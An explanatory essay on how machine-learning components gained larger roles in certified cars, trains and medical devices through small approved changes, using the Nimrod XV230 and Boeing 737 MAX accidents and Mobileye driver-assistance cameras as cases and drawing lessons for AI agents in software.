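# How machine learning entered certified cars, trains and medical devices by small steps, and what this suggests for AI agents in software

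## Certification, safety cases and the rules for changing a certified system

In machine learning, engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. Since the early 2010s it has spread into products that can hurt people when they go wrong, such as cars that brake for pedestrians, software that reads medical scans, and cameras that inspect railway track. Engineers call such products safety-critical, and someone usually has to formally declare them safe before they reach the public. Engineers often added machine learning to products that were already approved, and then gave it a larger role. For example, a camera that at first only warned the driver might work the brakes some versions later. In some cases, but not all, someone with authority decided that a trained program should do that job. It is similarly unclear whether anyone has made that decision for office software,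 where assistants that used to complete sentences can now send messages and run code.

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. How it enters an approved product, and how its role grows afterwards, depends on certification rules and practices much older than machine learning.

### Who certifies, and how strictly

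A certified system is a product or service that has been formally declared to meet set requirements, and it matters whether an authority, an accredited assessor or the maker itself made that declaration.

Prior approval means that an authority examines a product before anyone may sell it. Cars in Europe need type approval, in which the authority approves a model and the maker can then sell every car that conforms to it. The US Food and Drug Administration also reviews many medical devices before sale, often by comparing them with an older device already on the market. European railways rely on independent assessment, in which an accredited outside body checks the product and is normally paid by the company seeking approval. American carmakers use self-certification, which means they declare that their own products meet the standards. No federal official approves a new model before sale, though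 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and order a recall afterwards.

For learned components, the most important part of these rules is where they create a decision point, a moment when someone with the authority to refuse considers whether a learned component should take on a given function. Prior approval can create a decision point for a new product if the application mentions the learned component. Under self-certification, the only person able to refuse may be a manager at the company that wants to ship the feature.

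No form of certification guarantees zero risk. The U.S. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below what society will tolerate. That level depends on the circumstances, and the Wright brothers, for example, accepted far more risk than an airline passenger does.

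Engineers translate this into integrity levels, which require more rigour the worse a failure would be. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, and the railway standards use a scale from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft SIL 4. A SIL 1 function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, and a SIL 4 function less than once in 100 million hours, which is over 11,000 years. Nobody can test software for that long, so for software the standards prescribe more review, stricter design rules and heavier testing as the level goes up.

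Cars have their own scale, ASIL A to D, which takes into account whether the driver could still control the situation after a failure. Makers therefore have a reason to start with an advisory function, which informs a person who is then treated as making the safety decision. If the driver can ignore a false warning, the failure seems mild and the grade stays low.

### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases grew out of disasters, including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough chemical works explosion and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

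Suppose a driverless cart carries linen through a hospital basement. The claim in its safety case is that the cart is acceptably safe for this work. The main hazard is that it runs into somebody. The argument is that a laser scanner cuts the motor as soon as anything comes within 1.20 metres ahead, and a fully loaded cart at top speed then stops in 0.80 metres, which leaves a gap of 0.40 metres. The evidence consists of fifty braking tests and the scanner's test certificate. The context is level, dry floors, loads of up to 200 kilograms, and corridors where only trained staff walk.

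Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues stress that the argument must explain how the evidence supports the claim. Fifty braking tests don't show that the cart is safe until someone compares the 0.80 metres with the 1.20 metres. They also want a separate argument for why the first one deserves confidence. For the cart, that would cover why fifty tests are enough.

A safety case depends just as much on context. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same in a retirement home and in a factory, with different hazards in each. Moving the linen cart to the children's ward would invalidate its safety case, even though the cart itself is unchanged, because a child can run out of a doorway half a metre ahead of it.

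### Why a learned component is harder to assess

The cart's scanner follows a rule to cut the motor if the distance is under 1.20 metres. An assessor can find the requirement on paper and the line of code that implements it, then run the test that checks it.

A camera and a neural network could replace the scanner, with engineers training the network on pictures of corridors with and without people. The system must still stop for people, but nobody knows how to write down what a person looks like in pixels. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Since nobody can collect an example of every possible input, that specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming that the network behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between the examples.

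Traditional checks on safety software include tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. Neural networks also lack this link, because their behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted in training, and no particular number corresponds to "person in a wheelchair". The National Academies say the traditional checks "may not be sufficient" for learned components.

A system's behaviour also depends on its training data in ways that engineers did not intend. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital can make more errors at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Assessors face a further difficulty because engineers can change a network's behaviour by retraining it on new pictures, without altering the program around it.

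That leaves testing, which the National Academies favour doing by scenario. Engineers list the situations the system will meet and demand lower error rates where an error would do more harm, and a separate team collects its own test data. But some of the assumptions behind these tests cannot be checked before deployment, above all the assumption that future surprises will resemble known ones. The 2025 study also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they do worst on rare events. Many such components were already in service by then.

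McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York, are more optimistic. They hold that established safety methods still apply to autonomous systems but need additions, and they describe a procedure for building a safety case for the learned component itself, with evidence on whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The two views differ less than they seem to, because under both, a learned component needs a different argument from the rule-based part it replaces. If a maker swaps one for the other and keeps the old safety case, that case no longer describes the product.

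### The change test

Certified systems usually change after approval. Suppliers stop making a chip, attackers find a vulnerability in the software, or customers ask for features. If every modification required the whole product to be certified again, makers would put off repairs, including ones that make it safer. Most certification regimes therefore have a change test, a rule for deciding whether a modification needs a new assessment or can go ahead under the existing approval. The wording varies, but the test typically depends on whether the change could significantly affect safety or gives the product a new purpose. The maker is typically the first to apply the test to its own change, so an outside assessor may never hear of a change that the maker decides needs no new assessment.

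The assessment of a change depends heavily on the baseline. A maker can compare the new version with the previous one or with the last fully assessed version. European railway law requires companies to consider earlier changes too, but comparing with only the previous version is easier.

Even a careful engineer may struggle to tell whether a change affects the safety case. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* argues that a safety case should always be kept true of the current system. It finds that in practice engineers often handle changes informally and subjectively, partly because many safety cases don't state the context and assumptions that a change needs to be checked against.

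Suppose the hospital's change test allows any change to the linen cart that lengthens its stopping distance by no more than 5 per cent over the current version. A heavier battery, a taller cage, harder tyres and a software update that delays braking by a few hundredths of a second each pass. Ten such changes, each at the limit, increase the stopping distance from 0.80 metres to 0.80 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.30 metres. After the eighth change, the cart stops in 1.18 metres, just inside the scanner's 1.20. After the ninth, it needs 1.24 metres and can hit someone whom the scanner detected in good time.

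Every change passed, but a single request to lengthen the stopping distance by 63 per cent would have failed. Even the second change would have failed if it had been compared with the original 0.80 metres.

Someone might eventually check the stopping distance by comparing 1.24 with 1.20, but no such number measures the role of a learned component. Suppose the hospital fits the cart with a camera and a trained program that records what the scanner stopped for, mostly plastic curtains. A later version shows the program's label to a porter, who can release the cart from a screen. The porter nearly always agrees with the label, so an update lets the cart release itself when the label is "curtain". Each change is modest, but after the last one a learned component determines whether the cart drives on towards an obstacle, while the safety case still describes a scanner that cuts the motor.

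In creep, a learned component's role grows through steps that people approve or let pass with little scrutiny, one at a time, and nobody ever decides whether to accept the total change.

### Decisions that nobody takes

There is a literature on outcomes that nobody chose, and its main ideas did not come from machine learning. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1966 of the "tyranny of small decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people who could went by car, bus or plane. In May 1959 the line closed for lack of revenue, to the dismay of its commuters. They had made many choices about single trips but had never voted on whether Ithaca should have a railway. Kahn claimed only that a hundred people who each make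 a small choice would not necessarily have voted for the combined result.

Something similar happens inside government offices. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (Weiss, 1980) draws on interviews with 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies. A great many did not think they made decisions. The word caused so much discomfort in trial interviews that the researchers removed it from nearly every question. Weiss argues that policy builds up gradually. Staff at a local programme ring the agency to ask what to do about too many applicants, and a staff member there improvises an answer. Callers from three more cities get the same answer, and it soon becomes policy. Small steps like these close off the alternatives "without anyone's awareness that he or she was deciding". Officials at the top often felt they were rubber-stamping what the offices below had already settled.

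In Weiss's account the steps have no particular direction, whereas in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) they tend towards the boundary of what is safe. People at work look for easier ways to do a job, management pushes for cheaper ones, and together these pressures move everyday practice towards that boundary. Systems with several layers of protection are prone to this because nothing visible happens when one safeguard lapses. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people in charge of its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each been economising separately, and none of them could see the combined effect. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift. This is some evidence that the mechanism is coherent, though it doesn't show how often real organisations drift this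 way.

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, also describes systems moving into a high-risk state "without any particular decision to do so". She calls this process asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, and it broke up within a minute of launch in 1996. A system's setting can also change. The designers of early programmable pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to use the devices in children. In a certified system, the safety case can become outdated in the same way.

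Kahn, Rasmussen and Leveson mostly start from a bad outcome and trace its causes. Nobody writes an accident report about an organisation that changed by small steps for twenty years without harm. This literature therefore explains well how small steps can go wrong, but it provides very little evidence of how often they do.

### Creep and planned gradual introduction

That gap matters because small steps have several advantages. An early failure does less damage, engineers can usually undo a small change, and each stage yields evidence for the next. The case is stronger for learned components. If some of the assumptions behind the tests can't be checked before deployment, engineers have to check them through limited, closely monitored use. Frequent change is also part of keeping some systems safe. The National Academies find that systems working in the open world, where new kinds of vehicle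 or new diseases appear, need engineers to continually detect what is new, collect data on it and retrain the system.

In planned gradual introduction, unlike creep, somebody decides in advance what the stages are and what conditions must be met to move from one to the next, and somebody has the power to stop. Clinical trials of new medicines work this way. They start with a small group of people and move on to larger groups, and a regulator can halt them.

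The hospital could have treated its camera the same way. Its safety board would have written down on the first day that the aim was a cart that releases itself. It would have limited the camera to recording for six months, compared the labels with what was actually in the corridor, and gone further only if the program had never mistaken a person for a curtain. The steps might have been the same, in the same order, but someone would have examined the last one carefully before the hospital took the first.

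The distinction is not always clear. A company may publish a roadmap and never hold back a stage, while a series of unplanned updates may get a thorough review partway through. A plan is therefore weaker evidence than a record that someone reviewed the combined changes while it was still possible to stop.

### Three questions for every case

For any particular car, train, medical device or office program, three questions help to tell creep from a planned introduction.

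1. Who decided that a learned component should take on this function? The answer has to be a person or body that could have refused and that knew the component was a learned one. Approval of a whole product, on an application that never mentioned it, does not count.
2. What did the maker have to show under the change test? Here the baseline matters, and so does who applied the test, and whether a move from advising a person to acting alone counted as a new purpose.
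3. Did anyone rewrite the safety argument? Fresh test results in an old folder are not a rewrite. The argument has to explain why the system is safe with the learned component doing what it now does, in the place where people now use it.

Each update to the linen cart was approved individually, without anyone approving the cart that resulted from them all. The change test required only that each version stay close to the previous one. Nobody has opened the safety case since the cart's first delivery.

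## Two accidents from accumulated changes without machine learning: Nimrod XV230 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The linen cart example is invented, but investigators have studied two real accidents in which engineers kept changing an approved aircraft and the safety argument did not keep up with the changes. Neither aircraft had a learned component. The Nimrod had a fault in its pipework, and the 737 MAX had a fault in software whose rules engineers had written by hand. The two cases therefore show what can go wrong without machine learning, which makes them a useful baseline for cases that involve a learned component.

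### The Nimrod's duct, cooling pack and refuelling system

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft derived from the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when the crew received fire and smoke warnings. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry.

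The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* blames design flaws from three decades. In about 1969 the maker, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to *Risk management*, in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, the duct ran close to a tangle of fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment where fuel could pool. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack. A contributor to the forum thread *Nimrod Airworthiness* writes that the duct had to be full of hot air whenever this pack was running, so the fuel system spent more time next to a hot pipe. A forum post is weak evidence, but this claim would explain why the pack mattered. In about 1989 British Aerospace installed permanent equipment for refuelling in the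 air. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling.

By 1989, one compartment contained a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, and fuel could enter the compartment by a new route. The compartment had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it in flight.

The duct was a fire hazard from the start and later changes made the layout worse, so this is not a pure case of harmless steps adding up. There were also warnings. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) described fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to treat as normal. A duct on another Nimrod burst in November 2004. Yet he found in *XV230 Chapter 13* that management was not monitoring trends in the leaks or analysing past duct failures.

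### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

The Nimrod had flown for three decades before new regulations required a safety case for it, from September 2002. Work on the safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

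Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were at the handover meetings in 2004. One of these hazards, H73, was a fire caused by the cross-feed duct. The project team later rated it "Tolerable" on grounds Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

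He put much of this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption was understandable, but a clean record is limited evidence of safety. A fleet that averaged one fire per 100,000 hours would still have a 5 per cent chance of flying 300,000 hours without one. Flying that long without a fire is therefore good evidence against a higher rate, but weak evidence against a lower one. A clean record also reflects only the aircraft's condition, equipment and use at the time. The Nimrod had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for about half of those 30 years, and the RAF had flown the fleet much harder since the late 1990s.

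The Nimrod's safety case was the best occasion to judge whether a hot duct and a refuelling overflow could share a compartment. The project team did make a decision then, rating the hazard tolerable, but it had not done the analysis.

It is harder to establish what British Aerospace had to show in 1979 and 1989 because, according to the same forum contributor, the records of how the ministry and the manufacturer cleared the design are incomplete. AAPWG, a UK military working group on ageing aircraft, now advises that an aircraft that has been modified, or has been in service for some time, will probably need a zonal hazard analysis of the whole airframe. Engineers check the aircraft area by area for dangers that arise where systems sit close together. This analysis is well suited to finding a hot pipe next to a fuel pipe, regardless of when each was installed.

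The Nimrod had no earlier safety case to rewrite. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft were often "archaeological" exercises in decades-old paperwork, which described the aircraft as designed and ignored its age. He agreed with safety engineers at the University of York that it is counter-productive to try to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written at the start. They wanted people writing a safety case for an old aircraft to start with the hazards of the aircraft in use and ask which ones still needed work.

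### How the 737 MAX kept part of its 1967 approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA certifies a derivative by amending the existing type certificate, whereas an entirely new design needs a new one.

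Section 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the changed product rule, determines which safety rules a derivative has to meet. After the MAX accidents the FAA convened a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, and their findings, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), explain how it works. By default, the change and everything it affects must meet the rules in force on the day the maker applies. The maker may use older rules, going back as far as those in the existing approval, if it can show one of the following:

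- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the newest rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

Unaffected parts of the aircraft need no new assessment. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012, and the aircraft was certified under a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, plus a few later ones that Boeing chose to meet.

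Like other change tests, this one lets a maker fit a new engine without proving every door and seat rail again. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to its predecessors. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the House committee found Boeing had decided against requiring extra simulator training for pilots, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to run.

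### How MCAS gained authority

The size and position of the MAX's engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

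Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn. Airline pilots hardly ever fly them. Boeing later extended the software to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time in the early design and by 2.5 degrees in the final one. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described this as a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

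The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety and hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents it sent to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as one complete function. According to the House committee's report, as quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, the final version of MCAS relied on a single angle sensor, and Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

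The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, noted that Boeing's hazard assessments also relied on assumptions, based on FAA guidance, about how quickly pilots would recognise a failure and respond. AirlineGeeks reports that Boeing assumed about four seconds for MCAS, while its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because its description had disappeared from the draft crew manual during certification.

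The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights and pushed the nose down.

### Who approved the final version

The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, so formally it made a decision. But it had delegated a high share of the detailed approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, which is normal practice around the world. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's engineers knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It is hard to say that anyone outside Boeing decided that software reading one sensor should be able to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

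The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It judged the process effective for individual changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects, interactions between systems and pilots' responses. The rule did not require an analysis of all the interactions across the aircraft. It also did not cover the growth of MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because that happened before the MAX was certified. In a development programme of about five years, a function can grow a great deal before there is an approved version to compare it with.

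The MAX never had an overall safety case of the British kind. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make their own safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes this as workable because airliners operate in a stable and well-understood setting. The part of Boeing's argument that covered MCAS was the safety assessment it had not consistently updated.

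One objection is that bad engineering and dishonesty were the main causes of the 737 MAX accidents, and accumulated changes played a minor part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A more candid company might well have caught the problem under the same rules. Still, a required analysis of the whole aircraft would have made MCAS much harder to overlook, whether or not the engineers were honest. A similar objection applies to the Nimrod, where Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and cynicism.

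In both aircraft, a competent engineer who looked could have found the hazard. On the Nimrod, the duct ran beside the fuel pipes, and on the 737 MAX, MCAS relied on one sensor. But nobody had properly examined either aircraft as a whole with the latest changes included. With a learned component, an engineer might examine the whole system and still miss the hazard, because no line of code contains it. Machine learning adds that difficulty, but outdated assessments and comparisons that ignore cumulative change were already causing harm without it.

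### What the reforms achieved

Britain set up an independent regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. The Authority rewrote the regulations, and its *RA1205 Issue 8* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the UK military register. Haddon-Cave had also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe, but the government refused, saying a new name would cause confusion.

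The evidence on whether safety cases improved is mixed. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, which includes updates from 2012, found that operators and maintainers were increasingly involved in safety cases. But the auditors did not examine in detail whether the safety cases had become shorter or more consistent. The Military Aviation Authority later admitted in its manual that safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with no coherent link between the evidence and the claim. It responded with new guidance that puts the argument first.

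The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), which covers all of UK defence, rates safety assurance as mostly "limited", although three of the eight organisations, including the RAF's Air Command, received a better grade. The inspectors also observed a tendency to mistake governance activity and expressions of confidence for actual control of risk. Haddon-Cave had called much the same habit "paper safety".

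In the United States, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also called for criteria for when an old design can no longer support modern safety rules and needs a new type certificate. Such criteria would in effect limit total change, which the existing rule did not do. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to mandate whole-aircraft safety assessments of significant design changes, using realistic pilot response times, and to make manufacturers update the assessments after each further significant change. It also directed the FAA to work with foreign authorities on the changed product rule.

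It will be a long time before accident figures show whether the reform works. The panel put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only some of those crashes are related to certification, so a few years of figures would look much the same with or without the reform.

### Cases known because they ended in disaster

Like the accidents that Rasmussen and Leveson studied, these two are known in such detail because people died and governments paid for inquiries. Most accumulated change evidently does not end in a crash. Haddon-Cave said that catastrophic accidents with such a long build-up are rare, and in the decade before the panel reported, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident while flying many aircraft that regulators had approved as derivatives of older ones. To estimate how often accumulated change does harm, someone would have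 to sample modified aircraft without knowing what became of them, and check how far each one's safety assessment had fallen behind the changes.

Hindsight also makes the mistakes look more obvious than they were. We now know that H73 was the hazard that mattered, but in 2004 it was one of many that BAE Systems had left open, and the crash had not yet shown the project team which one to read first.

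## Driver-assistance cameras: from lane warnings to automatic braking

Many new cars have a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen. Using its images, the car can warn a driver who drifts out of lane and brake when somebody steps into the road. The software that recognises the person uses machine learning, so its faults are harder to find than the Nimrod aircraft's hot pipe or MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

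One supplier, Mobileye, accounts for much of this history. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist, and Ziv Aviram founded it in Israel in 1999. It sells a chip and the software that runs on it, which other suppliers build into camera units for carmakers. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), a draft prospectus, Mobileye said it had won more than 80 per cent of the production contracts it had quoted for in the previous six years.

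### From a warning to the brakes

Trained pedestrian detectors existed before Mobileye. Before Shashua's lecture *The Convergence of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Towards Enabling Autonomous Driving* (2017) at MIT, his host showed a video of a Mercedes from 1995 with a computer in the boot. Researchers had trained its software on about 2,000 images of pedestrians, and it made roughly ten errors a second.

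Nine years later, *Pedestrian Detection for Driving Assistance Systems*, by Shashua, Gdalyahu and Hayun, described a prototype that Mobileye was moving onto its own chip. The software picked out about 75 patches of each camera image that might contain a person and scaled each one to 12 by 36 pixels. It divided every patch into nine overlapping regions and measured the directions of the edges in each. Simple classifiers, trained separately on nine groups of examples with different poses and lighting, turned these measurements into 117 scores. A method called AdaBoost then learned a weight for each score. The training set had 54,282 patches, about half of which showed pedestrians.

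On new image patches, the classifier detected 93.5 per cent of the pedestrians and wrongly labelled about one in twelve of the other patches as a person. At ten images a second, it had to classify 2.7 million patches an hour, so it would have raised around 200,000 false alarms every hour. The engineers wanted fewer than one every three hours, so they combined results from several images, added cues such as a person's gait, and trained the system to recognise poles, vehicles and other things it might confuse with people.

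In five hours of daytime driving, mostly in Tokyo and Jerusalem, the complete system detected 96 per cent of pedestrians who were walking into the car's path, with one false alarm. It did worse with people standing in the car's path, detecting 93 per cent of them and raising three false alarms during an hour in a busy part of Tokyo. Shashua and colleagues were already thinking of introducing warnings and stop-and-go cruise control first and active braking later.

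The dates below come from the prospectus, except the last, which comes from Shashua's slides *Computer vision, wearable computing and the future of transportation*.

| Year | New function | What the camera did |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Lane departure warning, in the first production cars (BMW, General Motors and Volvo) | Warned the driver |
| 2010 | Emergency braking for pedestrians, on the Volvo S60 | Braked, together with a radar |
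| 2011 | Collision warning | Warned the driver, without radar |
| 2012 | Lane keeping | Helped to steer |
| 2013 | Partial emergency braking | Braked, without radar |
| 2015 | Full emergency braking | Braked fully, without radar |

Driver-assistance cameras came to depend less on radar over time, a clearer trend than the move from warnings to braking. Mobileye's first chip, launched in 2007, already supported a version that used camera and radar together to brake for other vehicles. Volvo Cars' *Pedestrian Detection with full auto brake* (2010) announced a system that also used both sensors. It warned the driver, then braked fully if the driver did not respond. Volvo called it a world first, and its engineers Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson reported in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* (2010) that it could avoid collisions at speeds up to 35 km/h. Five years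 later, a Mobileye camera could order full braking without a second sensor to check it.

Adding functions was cheap once the camera was in the car. Mobileye told investors that many of its planned functions needed only a software update, and that the number of functions in a given model typically grew over time. Carmakers also earned credit for these functions in safety ratings. In 2014 Euro NCAP, which awards stars to new cars in Europe, doubled the weight of active safety systems in its score to 20 per cent, and it planned to add automatic braking for pedestrians to the score in 2016. In the United States, the number of models available with collision warning rose from 50 in 2011 to 167 in 2013, after the government began to promote it through its own rating programme.

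Meanwhile the learned component was changing. Deep networks, much larger models with many layers, had cut the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest from 25.8 per cent in 2011 to under 7 per cent in 2014. In his 2015 slides, Shashua called them the tool required for the next leap, which included finding the drivable road surface and predicting the car's path from more than lane markings. He also listed drawbacks, such as their need for huge training sets. Wccftech's *The Tesla AutoPilot* reported in December 2015 that Mobileye had put the first deep network on the road, in Tesla's cars. Mobileye (2018) listed road-surface detection and path prediction among the new features for that year's launches with 14 carmakers. The switch to deep networks in pedestrian braking is harder to date, because the feature could keep its name and purpose while the program behind it changed.

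### Who decided

Carmakers decided whether to use these cameras through a fairly demanding internal process. Mobileye says five to seven years passed between its first meeting with a carmaker and the first car on sale. During that time it explained its algorithms to the carmaker, whose engineers tested them in their own facilities and could reject them. Mobileye also planned in 2004 to start with warnings, which looks more like a planned gradual introduction than unplanned creep.

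But each contract covered a specific set of functions for one car model. A carmaker could approve lane warnings for one car and braking for its successor without ever deciding how much a learned component should do. The outside bodies that appear most often in Mobileye's account are rating organisations, which score how well a car performs in a test but don't judge whether a trained program is an acceptable way to achieve that performance.

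### Why a missed pedestrian might not count as a hazard

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, first appeared in 2011. The Volvo S60 was already braking for pedestrians by then, so the published standard helps explain how a learned component's role could grow afterwards, but not how the component first reached the brakes.

The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If the camera fails to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box, no part has broken and the program has run as its engineers built it. The driver is no worse off than in a car without the feature. An engineer can therefore class the miss as limited performance. False braking is different because the car does something dangerous that it would not have done without the feature.

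This is an inference from the standard's definition, not a finding from a carmaker's hazard analysis, but several company documents fit it. Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system*, a page from the S60 manual, describes the feature as an assistance tool and lists its misses as limits the driver should know about. The camera cannot detect a pedestrian who is less than 80 centimetres tall or carrying a larger item, and pedestrian detection switches off in darkness and in tunnels, even under street lights. Mobileye's 2014 prospectus, by contrast, treats avoiding false braking as crucial and notes that false braking by radar-only systems had led to recalls. For self-driving cars, which have no driver to catch a miss, Mobileye wants missed targets reduced to zero as well.

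When a company modifies an existing system, ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis, which the company does itself. Going from a warning to automatic braking adds false braking to the list of hazards, so it should trigger a good deal of new safety work. Replacing a small classifier with a deep network may add no hazards, because the hazard analysis covers what the car does, not what kind of program does it. The difference between the two programs should show up in the standard's later software stages.

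By 2017, Shashua estimated that false braking for pedestrians happened once in 30,000 hours of driving, or perhaps once in the time somebody owns a car. That rate was far lower than in 2004, but a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would still brake falsely about 10,000 times a year in total. The rate is also about three times the limit on dangerous failures for SIL 1, the lowest grade in the general industrial standard, though the comparison is rough because false braking on an empty road harms nobody.

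Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate before sale. Mobileye had more than 30,000 hours of driving data when it developed automatic braking. Even if the system had never braked falsely in 30,000 hours, Mobileye could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below one false braking per 10,000 hours.

### The same miss with two different drivers

ISO 26262 grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C1 means that nearly every driver could prevent the harm and C3 means that many could not. The standard combines the three grades in a table. If none of them is zero, the table gives the same result as adding the numbers. A total of 10 gives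 ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

The following ratings are illustrative and do not come from any carmaker. They also assume that the standard should rate the miss, although a strict reading of the standard's definition would exclude it.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
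| False full braking with a car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Missed pedestrian, attentive driver | S3 | E2 | C1 | 6 | QM |
| Missed pedestrian, driver who relies on the system | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |

When a car brakes falsely, the driver behind has very little time to react, and cars often follow each other closely. When the system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver brakes as he would in any other car, so the miss gets no safety grade. After three years of watching the system catch everything, the same driver may glance at his phone in town. The miss then needs ASIL B, even though the camera, the software and the pedestrian are the same. An engineer could reasonably choose E3 for exposure, which would raise the grades for the miss to A with the attentive driver and C with the distracted one, still two grades apart.

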